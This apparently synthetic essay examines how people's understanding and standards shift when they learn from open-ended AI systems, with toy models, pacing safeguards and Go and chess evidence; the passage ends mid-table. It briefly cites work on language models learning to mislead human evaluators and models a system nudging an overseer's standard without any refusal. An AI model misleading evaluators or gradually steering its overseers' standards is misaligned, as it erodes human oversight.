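# How human judgment changes when people learn from open-ended AI systems

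## What changes in a person who learns from an open-ended system

An open-ended AI system keeps producing things, called artifacts, that are new to the people watching it and that they can learn from. Artifacts may be game strategies, pictures, designs or proofs. The term "open-ended" gained prominence in research on artificial life and biological evolution. Researchers now also apply it to systems built on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents.

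Most of this research concerns the system, but the people who learn from it change too. As they study its artifacts, they understand more, and their standards for a good artifact may also change. This matters wherever human approval decides which artifacts a system keeps and builds on, because the people giving that approval have already learned from the system.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended from an observer's perspective if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer looks at the artifacts and tries to predict what comes next. The observer is usually a person or a group of people, but can also be another program. Later papers adopt this definition or argue with it.

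Hughes and colleagues' leading example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo trained first on games between human experts and then on hundreds of thousands of games against itself. The artifacts are the successive strategies that this training produced. They are novel to human professionals because they include moves that a professional would think very unlikely but that still win. They are also learnable, since Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it. But further training kept producing strategies that could beat even people who had studied the earlier ones.

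Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any moment, every future artifact would eventually be followed by one the observer predicts worse. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given later artifact better. Hughes and colleagues also give the example of a research student who reads another lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper the student reads makes the next one less baffling.

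A television showing random static is not open-ended, because an observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely and then has nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the novelty returns, but the system is not learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system's output is novel, and whether a person can learn from it, depends on the observer. An oracle who already knew perfect play would never find a Go program's strategies novel. An average amateur would find them novel early on, but at some point in the program's training would stop being able to learn from them because the play had become too strange to imitate usefully. Memory also limits what a person can learn. Someone working through increasingly hard Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is, and will then find the article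 on the chain rule harder to follow, however much they have read.

Hughes and colleagues did not count the foundation models of 2024 as open-ended under this definition, because those models learned from fixed datasets that an observer could in principle come to predict. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same definition but treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. They place language-model agents with persistent memory somewhere between static models and fully open-ended ones.

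### What the observer has to hold fixed

An observer, in this definition, consists of a statistical model and a loss function. The model predicts future artifacts from past ones and improves as the history grows. The loss function scores how badly each prediction missed and determines which features of an artifact count. Hughes and colleagues use it to capture what an observer finds interesting. In their example, a research student ignores a paper's font and attends closely to its new method, so a wrong guess about the font adds nothing to the student's loss. The choice of loss function matters a good deal. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) discusses rival measures of interest and notes that progress on a pre-defined objective is a reasonable measure only if the objective is reasonable.

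The observer must fix the loss function in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's artifacts, construct other artifacts that were novel and learnable, and use those to declare the system open-ended. This would be like the student judging a stack of papers by doing their own research instead of reading them.

Hughes and colleagues do not say what their definition implies for human observers, so what follows is an inference. Under the definition, a person's understanding can keep growing because the model can improve, but their sense of what matters cannot change because it is the loss function. The definition therefore does not account for a person whose priorities shift while reading.

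Simply dropping the condition would not help, because learnability compares the observer's errors at two times, and both must be measured the same way. Suppose the student slowly stops caring about methods and starts caring about typography, which the other lab never varies. Her prediction errors would fall almost to zero, and she would count as having learned a great deal when she had only switched to an easier question.

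One could treat the student before and after learning as two observers, each with her own fixed loss. Hughes and colleagues say the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed, so it would give a clear verdict for each. It would not show whether the change from one to the other was a gain, which anyone relying on the student's approval would want to know.

Another objection to the definition, which Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, is that a system could keep generating novel, learnable strategies without gaining information that improves its performance. They instead replace the observer's predictions with a reward and ask how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. Roughly, they call an environment open-ended if an agent must keep gaining useful information to keep improving.

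The word "useful" matters in this proposal because an observer can learn a great deal that has no bearing on the choice at hand. Suppose ten slot machines each pay a fixed, unknown amount. One pull reveals a machine's payout to unlimited precision, which is formally an infinite amount of information, but identifying the best machine never takes more than about 3.3 bits. For a human observer, the proposal has the same gap as the definition it is meant to replace. Both take the reward function as given from the start, so neither allows anyone's view of what deserves reward to change.

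### Understanding an artifact and approving of it

Learnability concerns prediction. Approval, or endorsement, is something else, and each can occur without the other.

The easier case to picture is a person who understands something without endorsing it. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems may produce dual-use creations. A chemist who is shown the design of a toxic compound, for example, may reject it because she sees exactly how it works, and learning more about it only makes her refusal firmer.

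A less clear-cut case comes from Go. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer-chess forum, quotes Michelle Kim's reporting for MIT Technology Review, in which Lee Sedol recalls learning the game as an art and says that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Lee objects to a way of playing, so he could accept that the machine's moves are strong, and he would still object if every move were fully explained. He may not fully understand the moves he declines to admire, so this is only a possible case.

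Even top professionals train on moves that Go programs recommend without understanding all of them. They have good reason to trust moves they cannot explain, because the programs win. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now practise with such programs daily and replicate the suggested moves, and the choices of the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, match the program's more than 37% of the time. That figure alone does not show blind copying, since a very strong player will often find the best move unaided.

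Understanding also varies in degree. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *how go players disempower themselves to ai* compares learning from a Go program to reading a mathematical proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than constructing one, and recognising a good move after a superhuman program has recommended it may not help a player find the next one. Another commenter replies that players have always adopted masters' new openings, mostly without understanding them. Both are opinions, but distinguishing degrees of understanding is useful because a person can become quite good at predicting what a program will play while having no idea why. The definition of learnability would count that as learning. For oversight, Hughes and colleagues also require people to at least partly understand the significance of what the system produces.

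### Broadening, revision and drift

When someone who rejected an artifact last year approves of it today, at least three different things may have happened.

One possible change is broadening, in which the person applies the same standard with a better understanding of what meets it. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played a stone, known as Move 37, that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is not a neutral source, but the point does not depend on his account. A good move in Go was one that helps to win both before and after the match, but the commentators came to understand better which moves do that.

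Revision is a change in the standard itself, for reasons that the person can state and others can check. Suppose someone grades a language model's lists of the well-known people and organisations named in tweets, and at first fails every list with fewer than three entries. After a few dozen tweets, the grader notices that many tweets name only one such person or organisation, and that the model has been padding its lists to three entries. The grader drops the rule, and a colleague can check the reason by reading the same tweets.

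In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) gave this task to nine industry practitioners, along with a tool called EvalGen that helped them turn their criteria into automatic checks. As the participants graded more outputs, they redefined old criteria and added new ones. One participant, who graded before writing any criteria, reported finding rules this way that the instructions to the model had left out. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first. The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model long since superseded. But *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a newer scoring tool, still takes as its starting point that people discover their criteria by engaging with outputs.

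Shankar and colleagues named the phenomenon "criteria drift", but "drift" is used more narrowly here to mean a change of standard that comes from exposure alone, with no gain in understanding and no reason to support it. For example, a judge of illustrations might spend a month looking at glossy machine-made pictures and come to find matte ones dull. She sees nothing in the pictures that she missed before, and if asked why gloss is better, she can say only that matte pictures now look wrong.

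Real cases are harder to sort, because the same added criterion could come from revision, drift or broadening. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing a model's outputs. Some were domain experts who had already written criteria from their own knowledge. The paper interprets the change as belief updating, in which people revise their standards in response to new evidence, but leaves open how far participants were merely reacting to the particular outputs they saw. An expert who adds a readability criterion after realising that a badly laid-out answer will mislead patients has revised a standard for a reason, while one who adds it after growing used to bullet points has drifted. If readability mattered to the expert all along and the outputs only brought it to mind, the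 change is closer to broadening.

Growing fluency with a set of criteria is poor evidence of better judgment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds grew more familiar with their assigned criteria but did not necessarily judge more accurately. In one instance, they rewarded apparent effort and length over factual accuracy. They may have favoured long answers from the beginning, so this does not establish that their judgment drifted.

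*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for a "Preference Science" to study how AI systems alter what people want. It draws a related distinction between preference change in general, permissible change and outright manipulation, and gives weight to people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. That distinction is about what is acceptable, whereas drift can happen without a manipulator, and the judge of illustrations might not even mind having drifted.

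### Educated observers or adapted ones

Hughes and colleagues argue that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. Once people can no longer understand the artifacts it produces, it becomes unsafe and stops being open-ended for them. They therefore favour designs that explain themselves or have teaching as a goal, and hold that any system worth building should help its human observers keep up with it. They regard steering such a system as a further, unsolved problem, even if people understand enough to give informed feedback.

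In a short passage on the reshaping of human values, Sheth and colleagues warn that long exposure to a growing mass of artifacts may shift social norms, so that human preferences adapt to what the machines produce "rather than the system being aligned to human values." Inaccurate scientific claims, biased policies or deceptive practices might gradually come to seem normal. A system could meet the demand that its observers keep learning and still have this effect, because people can get better at predicting artifacts while their standards drift. The warning is compatible with what Hughes and colleagues want, but it implies that education in their sense is not enough.

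The warning also falls outside the formal part of Sheth and colleagues' own paper. They add a measure of alignment to the definition, noting that novelty and learnability alone do not supply one, and describe a failure in which an early artifact passes as aligned and a later one does not. The same observer, fixed at one moment, judges both artifacts, so the test captures a system that moves away from human values. If human values instead moved towards the system, the updated observer could pass the later artifact, and a check based on current approval would find no failure.

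Sheth and colleagues argue for this risk in the passage but give no measurements to support it. They cite a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues for the feedback loop. They support the claim that models can influence beliefs with 2024 work by Wen and colleagues on language models that learn to mislead their human evaluators. Misleading an evaluator is a serious problem, but it is different from changing what the evaluator values. Someone who approves a wrong answer because it looks right may still want correct answers as much as before, and would withdraw the approval on learning of the error.

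## A step-by-step model of the system and its observer

Hughes and colleagues write novelty and learnability as two inequalities about the observer's errors. In both, ℓ(t, T) is the loss, meaning how badly an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t predicts the artifact that arrives at a later time T. E stands for the average over any randomness in the system, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". The novelty condition is:

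∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: whenever the observer stops learning, any later artifact T is followed by some T′ that is, on average, harder to predict. The learnability condition is:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that an observer who has studied the system up to t′ predicts any later artifact T better, on average, than one who stopped at an earlier time t. A system can be both novel and learnable because novelty compares two artifacts for one frozen observer, while learnability compares two states of the observer for one artifact.

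Neither inequality limits how large the observer's loss can be when an artifact arrives. The loss could be very high every time, and the system would still qualify as open-ended as long as each new artifact slightly reduced the loss on later ones. This definition is too weak for oversight, which requires the observer to understand the artifacts at least partially.

### Where learnability fails

The learnability condition is strict. It fails if a research student reads even one paper that helps with nothing later. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more practical version, in which the probability that a longer history fails to reduce the loss stays below some small number δ. With δ at 0.05, this could happen in fewer than one comparison in twenty. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its behaviour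 stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training.

Human observers are limited in two ways. The Wikipedia reader forgets earlier articles. The average Go player may remember every game perfectly but still find a superhuman program's play too advanced to follow.

There is some evidence from chess that people differ in how much they gain from such programs. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 people on an online chess site where players could ask a strong program to mark every move of a finished game and show the best alternative. Players who asked for this feedback seemed to improve, but the average gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation. Stronger players used the feedback more often and benefited more from it. Weaker players may have been unable to follow the program, or may not have tried very hard, and the result does not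 distinguish between these explanations.

### When understanding keeps up

A small model makes the Go player's problem easier to see. All the numbers in it are invented, and nobody has measured them for real people. The observer meets one artifact per round. The artifact has a difficulty, the observer has a level of understanding on the same scale, and the gap is the difference between them when the artifact appears. The model has three settings:

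- v is the amount by which difficulty rises each round.
- a is the share of the gap that the observer closes by studying the artifact.
- w is the observer's reach. If the gap is larger than w, the observer learns nothing.

If the gap in one round is g, studying leaves (1 − a) × g of it, and the next artifact adds v:

next gap = (1 − a) × g + v

The gap stops changing when the next gap equals g, which gives a × g = v, or g = v/a. An observer who starts level with the system falls behind at first. But the observer closes a fixed share of the gap each round, so a wider gap means more learning. The gap grows until the observer learns as much each round as the system adds, then stays constant.

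This works only if the constant distance, v/a, is within reach, meaning at most w. So v can be at most a × w, the most this observer can learn in one round. With a = 0.2 and w = 10, that limit is 2.

| Round | Gap if difficulty rises by 1.5 | Gap if difficulty rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 55.1 |

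At v = 1.5 the gap settles at 7.5, and the observer keeps learning indefinitely. At v = 3 the gap could settle only at 15, which is beyond the observer's reach. Starting from no gap, the observer stops learning in round 5, and the gap then grows by the full 3 every round. If the loss is an artifact's difficulty minus the observer's current understanding, the system at v = 1.5 meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, novelty and learnability. At v = 3 it stays novel but stops being learnable in round 5.

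Slowing the system down after round 5 would not help, because the last artifact would still be out of reach even if the system stopped completely. The observer would have to go back to easier artifacts. A single large step can also put the system out of reach. An observer with a steady gap of 7.5 narrows it to 6 by studying, so a next artifact that is more than 4 harder is too far ahead, even if every later step is small.

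The average Go player might have a = 0.1 and w = 5, and so learn at most 0.5 per round. At v = 1.5, this player loses contact with the system in round 4, while the stronger observer in the table keeps up indefinitely, so the system is open-ended only for the stronger observer.

Biologists use similar arithmetic for populations in a changing environment. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes models in which the optimal value of a trait rises at a constant rate, and *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applies one of them, by Bürger and Lynch, to animals in a warming climate. A population that tracks the moving optimum ends up a constant distance behind it. If that distance exceeds a critical value, the population no longer replaces itself and risks extinction. After a sudden change, evolution can rescue a population only if the initial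 mismatch is not too large, much as the observer can survive a small leap but not a big one. The similarity is mathematical and is not evidence about how people learn.

### How a standard moves without a single refusal

The other half of the model leaves understanding out. Picture the judge of illustrations again, and a line that runs from matte to glossy. Her standard s is the point on this line that looks right to her. As the filter, she accepts any picture within a tolerance t of that point. Each picture x that the system shows her also moves her standard a share b of the way towards it:

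next standard = s + b × (x − s)

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses an equation of the same form for the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them often. The equation is an assumption here, and whether human standards really move this way is an empirical question.

Let b = 0.1 and t = 1, and let the system always show the glossiest picture she will accept, which is exactly 1 above her standard. She approves it, and her standard moves up by 0.1. The next picture is 1 above the new standard, so she approves that too. After 100 rounds her standard has moved by 10, ten times her tolerance, and she has never refused a picture. Under her original standard she would have accepted only the first, because the second is 1.1 above that standard and the hundredth is 10.9 above it.

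If a coin flip decides each round whether the picture comes from the glossy or the matte edge, she still sees equally extreme pictures and her standard still moves by 0.1 every time, but most of the steps cancel out. After n equal steps in random directions, the typical distance from the starting point is the step size times the square root of n, so after 100 rounds it is about 0.1 × 10 = 1.

The difference between 1 and 10 comes entirely from direction, and it grows with time. After 10,000 rounds the distances would be about 10 and 1,000. A system with an incentive to push one way would therefore never need to show her anything she found outrageous. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studies a related problem, in which a strategic agent places one opinion per period to draw as many people as possible into a chosen range. Finding the best campaign proved extremely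 difficult even with very few people and ten periods, but pushing the judge one way needs no such planning.

### The same record from learning and from drift

In this example, all the artifacts are sound. The observer whose understanding keeps up at v = 1.5 approves those within her reach and refuses the rest because she cannot check them. She approves 100 in a row. With her initial understanding, she would have refused 94 of them, because every artifact from the seventh onwards has a difficulty above 10. The judge of illustrations also approves 100 in a row, and she would have refused 99 of them by her original standard.

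Both logs show unbroken approval of things that would once have failed. The first case is broadening, because the observer has applied the same rule throughout and can now follow more. The second is drift, because the judge has learned nothing about the pictures that would support her new taste.

More data of the same kind would not separate the two cases, because their equations are the same apart from the cut-off at w. Understanding moves a share of the way towards each artifact the observer can follow, and the standard moves a share of the way towards each picture. The limits on these changes also have the same form. In one round, understanding can rise by at most a × w, and accepted pictures can move the standard by at most b × t.

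Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a similar formal result about inferring what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they show that an agent's behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a way of planning and a set of goals. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some simple but wrong splits lead to very bad results for the agent. They conclude that the split requires normative assumptions that cannot be obtained from observation alone. The parallel with understanding and standards is loose, and an overseer can use more evidence than behaviour. For example, a colleague can ask the observer to predict the next artifact or explain why this one is good, and the answers would add information that is not in the log of approvals.

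### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is reasons. The grader who stopped demanding three names from every tweet had noticed something about tweets that a colleague could check. Neither equation represents such reasons. A picture moves the judge just as far with an excellent argument as without one, so the model covers broadening and drift but not revision.

The model also leaves out resistance. Besides mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues model how people's preferences move away from items that disappoint them and how their satisfaction returns to a baseline after a while. Even a weak pull back toward the starting point changes the result for the judge. If her standard slid back each round by 2% of its distance from the starting point, it would stop moving at 5, where the slide equals the forward push of 0.1, instead of rising without limit. Curmei and colleagues warn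 that their equations need testing before anyone applies them to a real system, and note that audits of real recommendation systems have not found effects as extreme as theoretical models predict.

The model also leaves out other people. Models of group opinion often include them through a rule called bounded confidence, which *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) describes. Two people's opinions move closer if they are already close enough, and otherwise stay the same. Over many meetings, the group settles into one or more clusters of opinion. Colleagues who had not seen the glossy pictures might limit how far the judge's standards shift, or she might shift theirs. The rule would also fix an odd feature of the standards equation, in which a shocking picture far outside her tolerance would move her standards more than a mild one. This makes no difference in the example, because every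 picture falls within her tolerance.

Even a little forgetting can make the observer lose contact with the system. Suppose the observer who keeps up at v = 1.5 also forgets 1% of her total understanding every round. She loses more as her understanding grows, so the gap never settles. She loses contact in round 45, and a slower pace would only postpone this. A more compact way of remembering could prevent it, such as one theorem that replaces a hundred separate cases. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that technology stays open-ended for humans only because people can compress knowledge into a form that their collective memory can hold.

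Finally, the model assumes that difficulty is a single number and that it rises steadily, and both assumptions might be wrong. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, so a winning strategy need not be hard to understand. Useful novelty also doesn't always arrive at a constant rate. Zhu and Van Roy show that when an agent chooses among infinitely many slot machines whose average payouts are unrelated, the useful information behind its rewards grows at most logarithmically. If difficulty rose logarithmically, each step would be smaller than the last, and an observer who had stayed within reach would gradually catch up.

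### Limits on pace

Because v must stay below a × w, an obvious safeguard is to slow the system down. Sheth and colleagues propose "artifact complexity budgets" that limit how fast, or how far, successive artifacts may change, so that human oversight can keep up. They see this as part of an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. If the goal is human understanding, the model supports capping both the average rise and the size of each step, because the observer can fall too far behind either gradually or in a single step.

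The budget is hard to set. Sheth and colleagues give no figure, and the right one depends on how much of the output people study and on a and w, which differ from person to person. If the observer in the table has time to study only every second artifact, a rise of 1.5 per artifact becomes a rise of 3 between the ones she studies, and she loses contact at the fifth of them.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this kind of overload may come well before AI systems produce anything too hard for experts. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing.

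Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. The team as a whole would need to understand thoroughly the design, how the implementation behaves and how the work was done, but would not have to explain a neural network's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If the team failed, development of that piece would stop until they had corrected the failure, and a unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release. Other pacing proposals use the system's capabilities or its computing power as the trigger.

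In the model, such an audit sets v to zero whenever the gap becomes too wide, and nobody needs to know a or w in advance. If the limit were a gap of 5, an observer with a gap of 7.5 would need two rounds of further study to get below it. The audit must happen while the work is still within the observer's reach, because a pause alone does not help an observer who has already lost contact.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about the human effort required. In its model of AI-assisted work, that effort grows in proportion to the task's size multiplied by the share of the task that is new. Better AI systems can reduce the effort, and the new share shrinks as people and agents work together, but human effort cannot fall below the rate at which new information appears. Slowing the system spreads the effort over more time without reducing the total.

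A speed limit can slow the change in standards but does not stop it. In the example of the judge, each picture is only 0.1 glossier than the one before, so a limit on the change between successive pictures might never take effect. If it did, and halved the change to 0.05, her standard would trail half a unit behind the pictures, well within her tolerance. She would still approve every picture, and the same movement would take about twice as long. A slower pace makes a lasting difference to understanding if it is below a threshold, but the standards equation has no such threshold, so any steady push, however slow, eventually moves the standard any distance. A comprehension audit would not detect this either, since the judge could pass an examination on how every picture was made.

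Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe. If this limit were measured from a fixed point, so that no picture could be more than 3 away from where the judge began, her standard could never move further than 3. But if each newly approved picture joined the list of safe ones, the limit would move with her. A fixed limit would, however, rule out good artifacts as well as bad ones. *The Novelty Bottleneck* holds that in truly novel work people do not know what they want until they see partial results, and someone who sees only what resembles the starting point has less chance to find out.

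## Evidence that people learn from machine discoveries

The model used invented amounts for how much understanding grew. Board games let researchers measure real gains, because whether a move helps to win doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Most of the evidence comes from Go and chess, and the rest comes from an experiment with a small puzzle that has an equally clear score.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

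Results between human players cannot show whether a whole profession has improved, since every game has a winner and a loser however well both of them play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, therefore used KataGo, an open-source Go program of superhuman strength, as a yardstick. They took more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the learning from AI there. For every move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two:

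quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97%.

The quality of human Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs. The estimates adjust for who was playing, so the rise is not just the result of strong newcomers replacing weaker veterans.

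Shin and colleagues also measured the novelty of each game. They found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted its number from 60. Games that become new earlier therefore score higher, with a new sequence at move 10 scoring 50. This score tends to fall over time because a growing database leaves fewer early sequences untried, but it jumped after superhuman programs arrived.

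Novel moves also improved more than other moves. Before 2016, a game's novel move, the one that departed from known sequences, was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to abandon tradition and explore, and that this may have improved their decisions.

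The data support this explanation only weakly. Each game has one first novel move among as many as 60 moves, so even with their larger improvement, these moves account for only about 3% of the total rise in quality. Novel moves might still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but the regression does not test that. Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

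### Whether the players only memorised

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves, which would have improved their play without much gain in understanding.

One test leaves out every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining 60% still rose after 2016, much as it did for all moves. This suggests that players did more than memorise the best moves, because memorisation alone should not have improved the moves where they played something else.

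Memorisation could still produce part of this result. Suppose a player regularly makes three mistakes, which lower her win rate by 1, 2 and 6 percentage points, an average of 3. If she memorises the right answer to the worst one, that move now matches KataGo's and drops out of the sample. The average loss from her remaining mistakes falls to 1.5 points, although she understands no more than before. A move memorised from a different program may also differ from KataGo's first choice, and would then count as the player's own.

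Two other tests avoid the problem of mistakes dropping out, because they keep all of a player's moves at a given stage. In the first, quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, and nobody can memorise the answer to every new position. In the second, quality rose for moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would have run out. Some of this improvement may still come from memory, because players can reuse memorised patterns in one corner of an otherwise new board.

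The last two tests concern novelty. The first novel move came earlier in the game even when it was not KataGo's choice. Shin and colleagues then added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, and dated them just before superhuman programs arrived so that moves players had copied from those games would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed, but the added games are only a sample of what a professional could have seen while practising at home.

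Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation, which is a fair reading of the five tests together. The data lack a comparison group, because no set of professionals went without the programs after 2017. The case for AI as the cause therefore rests on timing, which is good evidence given how little changed in the previous 66 years.

### Copied corners and variety

Professional Go players have copied some machine discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reprints the recollections of David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, trained for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that professionals now study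 the program's sequences and that these have become the norm in top-level play. He says much the same of Move 37, a shoulder hit that AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn early that such moves belong on the third or fourth. These are a developer's memories, and he did not measure how widely professionals adopted either idea.

If everyone adopts the same sequences of moves, the game may lose variety. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links exposure to AI in board games to convergence on fewer patterns, and other research that links it to greater novelty.

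These seemingly conflicting findings could both be true. If professionals gave up ten old corner patterns and adopted six new ones, each player would have fewer patterns to choose from. But the six new patterns could fill the four corners in 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 ways, and none of those openings would be in the database of earlier games. The novelty score would rise sharply even as the number of patterns fell, because it compares whole sequences with past games and does not count how many different patterns are in use.

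The jump might also be temporary. Cerioli and colleagues cite work in which professional openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then settled down. Shin and colleagues' games end in 2021, so their data cover only a few years after AlphaGo. A one-time switch from old conventions to new ones would be learning, but an open-ended system is defined by continuing to produce surprises that people can learn from.

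### Players leave more of the board unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues studied a different feature of Go, which they call strategic tension. For much of a game, some groups of stones are neither safe nor lost, and some areas belong to neither side. Tension is high when many of these unsettled groups and areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several at once.

To measure it, they asked KataGo to forecast who would end up owning each point on the board. They then added a stone at random and recorded how the forecast changed for every group and every contested area. After several such trials, they gave each pair i and j a link of strength

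w(i, j) = F(d) × |average of Δi × Δj| × √(Ei × Ej) / 19

Δi is the change in the forecast for i, and F(d) shrinks as the distance d between the two places grows. E depends on the size of a contested area or on a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. The 19 is the width of the board. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths, and it grows when many places are strongly linked.

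They applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Since 2016, the total for professionals has been slightly below that of Leela Zero, another strong program.

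Better play in general does not seem to explain this. Among players of different ranks in 2018 and 2019, tension fell steadily from beginners to experts, because beginners get into many small fights at close quarters. If professionals had only kept improving in the same way, their tension should have fallen. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that modern professionals have adopted a distinct style, closer to that of the programs. The argument is reasonable, but differences between ranks in one period may not show how the best players change over decades.

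The starting date is harder to reconcile with the paper's title, because the rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point to Crazy Stone as a possible influence. This program, from about 2006, used an early form of the search method later built into AlphaGo. Their evidence for its influence is the timing, and professionals may have begun to change their style for reasons unrelated to computers. Shin and colleagues found little improvement in move quality before 2016, so the early rise in tension came without a comparable gain in strength.

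Professionals have apparently learned to enter more complicated positions, but it is also unclear how well they play them. In positions where either side could still win, human error rates climbed through the late middlegame, while those of tournament programs seemed to stay low.

### Chess ideas taught to four grandmasters

The Go studies observe what players did after programs became available. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people particular ideas from a chess program and test whether they had learned them. The program, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. There was some reason to expect that people could learn its ideas, since *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had reported finding many human chess concepts in its network, although it had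 not been trained on human games.

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They searched for concepts in four steps:

1. They picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Ideas needed in these positions were probably ones that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with inferior lines that it had considered. They looked for a vector v that satisfied v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along an inferior one. They also kept the vector's entries small, so that most of them would be zero and the concept would be simple.
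3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and had to solve others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

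Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the screening. A concept counts as "new" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, so some player may already have had the same idea.

The pupils were four of the world's best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The results do not identify the players:

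| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
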